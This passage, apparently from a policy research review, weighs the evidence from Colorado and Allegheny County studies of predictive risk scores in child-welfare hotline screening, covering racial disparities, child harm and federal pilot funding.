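| Black children, below-median score | 69% | 32% |
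| Other children, below-median score | 27% | 30% |
| Black children, above-median score | 43% | 41% |
| Other children, above-median score | 32% | 31% |

Among low-scoring children, the gap fell from 43 points to about 2. (The paper's text puts the original gap at 60 points, which does not match its regression table.) The 40-point fall is statistically significant (p = 0.030 when the researchers reshuffled the treatment assignments). Under the model, this could happen if staff overestimate the average risk of Black children, because a clearer signal about each child makes them rely less on that average.

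However, only 170 of the 4,681 children were recorded as Black, and the smallest group compared had 23 children. Staff make one decision for a whole household, so a single family with three children can move that group's rate by 13 points. The 69% is also strange, because it means that without the score, staff investigated low-scoring Black children far more often than high-scoring ones, which is hard to explain by prejudice alone. Some of the fall may just reflect an unusually high rate in the control group.

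The result also depends on how the researchers measure risk and race. It holds when they leave out Hispanic children or those with no recorded race, who are 29% of the sample. It is no longer significant when they add race information from hospital records (a fall of 22 points), or when they use the full 1–20 score, as they had registered, instead of splitting children at the median. Across all scores, the gap for Black children narrowed by 13 points, with a standard error of 11. The trial gives some reason to hope that a score can reduce unnecessary investigations of Black families, but the true effect is probably smaller than 40 points.

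Fewer investigations are an improvement only if the children were safe. Low-scoring Black children had similar harm index values with and without access to the score, but Grimon and Mills acknowledge that the sample is too small to rule out an increase in harm. The developers' earlier check of the Douglas County tool did not settle whether high scores signal severe harm for Black children, so a low score may be weaker evidence of safety for them than for other children.

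### Disparities in harm

Disparities in who comes to harm are a separate matter, and there the evidence is weaker. In the control group, Black, Hispanic and low-income children and girls all had higher harm index values than other children. The 2026 estimates suggest that access narrowed each gap by between 55% and 82%:

| Group | Children | Gap without the score | Change in gap with access | p-value of change |
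|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 170 | 0.38 | −0.23 | 0.546 |
| Hispanic | 816 | 0.18 | −0.15 | 0.164 |
| Girls | 2,452 | 0.092 | −0.074 | 0.101 |
| Families on food stamps | 2,977 | 0.11 | −0.061 | 0.172 |

None of these changes is statistically distinguishable from zero. Even the original gap for Black children is uncertain, because its standard error is as large as the estimate, so a 62% reduction in it means little. The researchers registered comparisons by race, ethnicity and income, and added gender later.

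The 2025 version nevertheless called the combined evidence strong, because a joint test rejected the hypothesis that none of the gaps had changed (p < 0.001). Grimon and Mills have since traced that result to a software error, and the corrected test is not significant.

They now make a Bayesian argument instead. They start by assuming that every change in a gap, from a 200% reduction to a 200% increase, is equally likely, then update on the trial's data. This flat starting assumption adds almost no information, so the p-values above translate fairly directly into probabilities. The probability that the gap narrowed is about 95% for girls compared with boys, a little over 90% for Hispanic and low-income children, and only about 70% for Black children. These figures fairly summarize estimates that lean one way. They can't be multiplied together to make stronger evidence, because the groups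 overlap, and a Hispanic girl whose family gets food stamps counts in three of them. They also depend on the flat starting assumption. Someone who started out believing that most interventions barely change health disparities would be much less convinced.

### Would the score have done better alone?

If the score predicts harm and staff did not follow it, the county might have done better to let it decide. The trial could not test this directly, because the legal rules on investigations do not follow the score. Grimon and Mills simulated it with the control group. They ranked children by score, supposed that the county investigated the top 30%, and worked out each child's harm as follows:

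| | Score would investigate | Score would screen out |
|---|---|---|
| Staff investigated | Use the child's actual harm | Assume no extra harm without a visit |
| Staff screened out | Subtract an assumed benefit of a visit | Use the child's actual harm |

Where staff and score agree, the outcome is already known. Where staff investigated and the score would not have, the researchers give automation the benefit of the doubt by assuming that the child loses nothing. In the remaining cell, the simulated harm is

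max(y − R, H)

where y is the child's actual harm index, R is the assumed benefit of an investigation, and H is the index of a child with no relevant hospital visits. The floor matters because a visit cannot reduce harm that a child never suffered. The researchers tried values of R from zero to four standard deviations.

Under these assumptions, automation can never look worse than staff working without a score. Even so, for values of R below 1, average harm was lower when staff decided with the score than under the automated rule, and for larger values it was about the same. The difference is not statistically significant, so the trial does not show that staff with a score protect children better than the automated rule would.

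Grimon and Mills consider values of R below 1 realistic, because children in foster care average only about half a standard deviation more harm than others. That average is weak evidence of how much a visit might help one of the few children who are badly hurt. Values below 1 are also hard to reconcile with their main result. The number of investigations did not rise, so if redirecting them explains the entire 0.050 fall in harm, and each visit lowers harm by one standard deviation, at least five in every 100 children must have received an investigation they would not otherwise have had, which is a sixth of all investigations. If a visit lowers harm by only half a standard deviation, the share is a third. Staff may have changed their choices that much without changing the rate at any score, but it seems at least as likely that visits help some children enormously or that the true fall in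 harm is smaller.

The case against automation is stronger on the question of who gets investigated. Here the simulation needs almost no assumptions, because the ranking alone determines whom the county would visit. The automated rule would have investigated significantly more Hispanic and low-income children than staff did without the score, and the extra investigations would not have measurably reduced harm to these children. Estimated disparities by race, ethnicity, gender and income were smaller when staff had the score than under the automated rule, though some of these differences are imprecise.

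A milder form of automation would require an investigation whenever a child scores 20. In the 2025 version, children in the control group who scored 20 and were screened out later experienced harm almost 0.6 standard deviations above average, so such a rule might have helped them. When staff could see the score, they screened out just as many children with a 20, but harm among those children was 0.44 standard deviations lower (p = 0.071). Grimon and Mills conclude that staff had already achieved most of the benefit, and that the rule would have increased the county's investigations by a fifth for little gain. This is plausible, but it rests on a small group and a result that falls short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

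All of these comparisons concern a score that predicts removal. The researchers also simulated a rule with perfect foresight, which investigates the 30% of children who will later suffer the most harm. This rule would have screened out two-thirds of the families that staff investigated, and it would have outperformed staff who had the score if a visit lowers harm by more than half a standard deviation. A rule based on the researchers' own model of harm performed much worse, possibly because the model predicts so poorly.

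## What do the Colorado trials add to the evidence from Allegheny County?

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gives its risk score more power than either Colorado county did. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST), in use since August 2016, comes from the same developers and also ranks referrals from 1 to 20. But when the score is 18 or higher and the household includes a child under 16, staff see a "high-risk protocol" notice instead of a number. The default is then to screen the referral in, and screening it out requires a supervisor's approval. Since November 2018, the default for some low-scoring referrals without young children has been to screen them out, but staff can override that recommendation without a supervisor's approval.

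Supervisors overrode about a quarter of the tool's default screen-ins in the early period, according to a 2024 research summary by the Allegheny County Department of Human Services. The summary also describes a glitch that displayed some wrong scores in the first year. Staff could not see the correct scores, but their decisions followed those scores more closely than the displayed ones, so they were evidently weighing other information.

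The AFST affects only the referrals that staff can choose whether to investigate, which mostly allege neglect. Pennsylvania law requires an investigation whenever a referral alleges abuse as the state defines it. The families also differ from those in Colorado. More than half of Allegheny's referrals involve a Black child, compared with about 4% of the children in the Grimon–Mills trial.

### The racial gap before and after the AFST

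Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, studied 79,725 neglect referrals from January 2010 to September 2019. They measured how much more often staff screened in referrals involving Black children than those involving only White children, and compared that gap before and after staff began using the AFST. Anything that changed screening equally for both groups cancels out in this comparison.

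The gap in screen-in rates between referrals involving Black children and other referrals fell by 3.3 percentage points, from 10.9 to 7.6 (95% interval for the fall: 1.9 to 4.7). It fell mainly because fewer Black families were investigated. The unadjusted screen-in rate fell by 4.0 points for referrals involving Black children and by 0.7 points for the others. Among referrals with the same risk score, the gap started at 6.4 points and fell by 3.1.

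The largest change was among referrals scoring 18 to 20, where the gap fell by 6.0 points from 9.2 and staff investigated more referrals than before. A default of screening in high-scoring referrals can narrow the gap without taking race into account. Suppose staff would otherwise screen in 70% of high-scoring referrals involving Black children and 60% of those involving White children. If the default reverses half of the decisions to screen out, the rates rise to 85% and 80%, and the gap halves.

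For removals within three months of a referral, Rittenhouse and colleagues could add a control group. The AFST could not affect the screening of abuse referrals, because the county had to investigate them all. The researchers therefore calculated how much the Black–White removal gap changed among neglect referrals and subtracted the change among abuse referrals. Their unadjusted estimates for 2015 to 2019 work out as follows:

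| Black–White gap in removals | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neglect referrals | 3.9 points | 2.0 points | −1.9 |
| Abuse referrals | 2.9 points | 2.7 points | −0.2 |
| Difference | | | −1.6 |

After adjusting for the allegations, the type of caller and the children's ages, the researchers estimate that the gap fell by 1.7 points, or 48%. This estimate is significant only at the 10% level, and its 95% interval runs from no change to almost closing the gap. The simpler before-and-after comparison, which uses all ten years, gives a similar but much more precise estimate of 1.9 points. Again, the change was concentrated among high-risk referrals. Investigators never see the score, so any effect on removals has to come from a change in which families they visit.

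Rittenhouse and colleagues checked whether staff had narrowed the gap by missing children in danger. They counted the referrals that staff screened out but that ended in a removal within six months. These fell from 1.5% to 1.2% of referrals involving White children and from 3.0% to 2.7% of those involving Black children. Investigations that did not lead to a removal also became slightly less common in both groups.

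The researchers conclude that the AFST probably left both groups better off. Among high-risk referrals, though, missed removals fell and investigations without a removal rose, as would happen if the county simply investigated more of them. The low- and medium-risk referrals are better evidence of improved judgment, because investigations without a removal fell and missed removals stayed about the same.

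Two of the three authors have a stake in the result. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan built the AFST under contract, still work with the county, and disclose interests in a data-analytics consulting company. Rittenhouse, the lead author, is an economist at the University of Texas and did not build the tool.

### What the Stanford evaluation found

The county also commissioned an evaluation from two Stanford researchers. In *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool*, Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2019) compared about 31,000 children referred before the AFST with about 34,000 referred afterwards. They mainly used an interrupted time series, which involves estimating the trend before a change and then testing whether the outcome jumped or its trend changed.

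A screen-in counted as accurate if the agency took further action after investigating or the child was referred again within 60 days. Screen-in accuracy rose, though part of the gain faded. A screen-out counted as accurate if nobody referred the child again within 60 days. Screen-out accuracy may have fallen slightly. Both measures are weak evidence about harm, because 60 days is a short time and a new referral depends on somebody noticing a problem and calling.

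The gain in screen-in accuracy was larger or lasted longer for White children, and it faded faster for Black children. Similarly, Rittenhouse and colleagues found that missed removals fell by 22% for White children and 11% for Black children. The AFST may have made screening rates more equal while improving decisions about White children more than decisions about Black children.

The Stanford evaluation also affects how much we can trust the before-and-after comparison. Screening rates were falling before the AFST, and Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince found that the tool and its accompanying policies halted the decline, with a larger effect for Black children. If investigations of Black children had already been falling faster, the gap might have narrowed anyway. Rittenhouse and colleagues found no consistent trend of this kind in data going back to 2010. The county's research summary also cites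 a later analysis by Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince that found a 32% reduction in the screening gap, almost the same as the 31% in the 2026 paper.

A second problem, harder to dismiss, is that when the county fully introduced the AFST, it also changed its rules on "field screens", short home visits that help staff decide whether to investigate. It had required them for households with a child under seven, but began requiring them only for households with a child under four. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince suggest that this change may explain the loss of screen-out accuracy, which occurred mostly among children aged four to six.

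Rittenhouse and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, the timing of the launch was unrelated to any other process change. But referrals involving Black children tend to include more young children, so a new age limit could affect the two groups differently. The abuse referrals can't serve as a control for this, because field screens were only an option for referrals that staff could screen out. The best support for the AFST explanation again comes from the high-risk group, where the gap narrowed most. The new field-screen rules did not cover these households, which were already due for an investigation.

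### What each design can show

Random assignment deals with both problems. In the Grimon–Mills trial, the same pool of staff judged families with and without scores, over the same months of the pandemic and under the same policies, so a trend or a new rule would have affected both groups. In Allegheny, researchers have to identify each rival explanation and find a way to test it.

The trial's other main advantage is its hospital records. Nearly everything the Allegheny studies measure is a decision by the agency or a new report to it. If staff screen out a child who is later badly hurt, and nobody tells the agency, the decision appears correct in the Allegheny data. Removal is also the outcome the AFST predicts, so the tool and the test of its accuracy miss the same harm. Only the Colorado trial links access to a score with an outcome the agency does not control, although the estimated reduction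 in harm is small and only just significant.

The 2026 Allegheny study is much larger, with roughly 40,000 referrals involving Black children, compared with 170 Black children in the Grimon–Mills sample. Its 3.3-point estimate has a standard error of 0.7 and falls well within the wide margin of error around the Colorado trial's overall estimate. The Allegheny figure is therefore the better starting point for estimating how much a score might narrow the gap in investigations.

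A before-and-after study can also detect changes that a trial within one office misses. In Colorado, staff who judged a control family without a score had often seen scores for other families. If seeing those scores led them to pay more attention to every family's history, control families would have benefited too, and the trial would understate the effect. Allegheny's comparison period came before any staff had used the tool, so this problem does not affect its comparison.

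### Why did the gap narrow in different places?

In Allegheny the racial gap narrowed most among high-scoring referrals, but in the Grimon–Mills trial it narrowed among low-scoring children. Allegheny's default rule is the obvious explanation. At the top of the scale, it strongly pushes staff to screen in the referral and hides the exact score, so they respond more to a recommendation than to a precise estimate of risk. The Colorado county had no such rule, so a low score could affect decisions only by informing staff, perhaps by reassuring those who had overestimated the danger to a Black child.

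But each gap also narrowed where it had been widest, among high-risk referrals in Allegheny and among low-scoring children in Colorado. A wide gap has more room to shrink, and Colorado's wide gap may have been partly due to chance. The findings also don't directly conflict, because the estimated gap in Allegheny narrowed at every level of risk. The default rule seems a good explanation for Allegheny, but the low-score effect in Colorado may not be real.

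### Evidence from other counties

Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, studied another large county in the western United States, where 17% of the children were recorded as Black. The county uses RED Teams, and its model has the same number of training records and predictors as the Douglas County Decision Aide, so it is probably the same model. After the tool launched in December 2021, only the morning teams could see the score because of a technical constraint.

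Haim and Vaithianathan report that access to the score led staff to investigate fewer low-risk referrals but no more high-risk ones. This is the reverse of the pattern in the Douglas County trial. The effect faded over time, even though staff seemed to consult the tool more often.

This looks like a weak natural experiment. Morning teams screened in 48% of children and afternoon teams 37%, but the two also received different kinds of referral. The records do not reliably separate morning from afternoon sessions before the launch, so the researchers could not check how much of this difference existed already. Their tables also conflict. In one, staff screened in 46% of children when they used the tool and 39% when they did not. In another, based on a smaller sample, use of the tool is associated with a rate six points lower. I put little weight on the size or even the direction of these effects.

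The fading of the effect in Colorado is more interesting because it also happened in Allegheny. The Stanford evaluators found that part of the accuracy gain disappeared, and in the 2026 study the overall screening gap dropped sharply in the year of the launch and then partly rebounded. Among high-risk referrals, where the default applied, the reduction lasted. Haim and Vaithianathan propose a similar rule for their county, under which teams would have to give reasons for screening out a high-risk referral. That might make the effect last longer, but it would also commit the county to more investigations based on a score that doesn't take the current allegation into account.

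Eiermann (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact Among US Children*, matched more than a million investigations from before and after 121 counties in eight states adopted risk models. Investigators used these tools after screening, when deciding whether to confirm maltreatment. Confirmations fell by about 1% overall. They fell among Black and Hispanic children, did not change significantly among White children, and rose among high-risk and poor children. Later confirmed maltreatment did not fall, and the effects varied by county.

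The Colorado results show that a tool can reduce racial disparities while increasing intervention in poor families. They also show that generalizing from one successful county is risky. They aren't a basis for predicting what a hotline score will do, because the trials involved a different decision.

### How federal policy uses the evidence

The federal government is now promoting these tools. President Trump's November 2025 executive order, *Fostering the Future for American Children and Families*, calls for states to make more use of predictive analytics in recruiting and retaining caregivers, matching them with children and directing federal funds. That clause does not mention hotline screening. The Administration for Children and Families (ACF), which is responsible for federal child-welfare funding, goes further and recommends risk models for child-safety decisions. Its March 2026 issue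 brief, *Modernizing Child Welfare Technologies and Tools*, draws on research and a December 2025 roundtable.

In May 2026 the agency offered $6 million for pilots. In its press release, *ACF Announces $6 Million for States to Pilot Predictive Analytics*, Assistant Secretary Alex Adams says that "promising use cases have been tested at county levels" and that ACF wants to help states scale them up. This description of the research is a fair reason to run more pilots but a less convincing reason to expect a particular result, because the county tools differed in how much power the score had and only the Grimon–Mills trial tested for effects on hospital visits.

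The official notice, *Predictive Analytics in Child Welfare Demonstration Grants* (2026), lists hotline intake as one of several possible uses. Applicants had to explain how they would recalibrate their models, set risk thresholds and allow for overrides. Evaluation was worth 10 of the 120 points, the same as a bonus for joining the administration's foster-home initiative, A Home for Every Child. The evaluation criteria covered progress, outcomes and data quality but did not require a control group.

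The notice also bars spending on research related to diversity, equity and inclusion, to the extent the law permits. Applicants still get credit for experience with "ethical and equity considerations". It is unclear whether a grantee could use the money to repeat the Allegheny analysis of racial gaps.

OFA Peer TA's *ACF Awards $6 Million to 10 Jurisdictions* (2026), a federal notice from August, lists the recipients as Indiana, Missouri, Nebraska, New Jersey, North Carolina, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas, the District of Columbia and the Muscogee (Creek) Nation. Each gets about $600,000 for a three-year project, according to StateScoop's *ACF awards $6M for testing predictive analytics in 10 child welfare jurisdictions*. Only some will use models to sort hotline referrals, while others will work on foster placements or paperwork.

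Adams told StateScoop that all the projects involve "decision support, not decision making". That description covers both Allegheny's tool, which a supervisor can always override, and a score that staff are free to ignore. States that choose the second kind should not count on Allegheny's results. ACF plans to track the pilots alongside data from A Home for Every Child, whose main target, the ratio of foster homes to children in care, can improve without any change in how many children come to harm.
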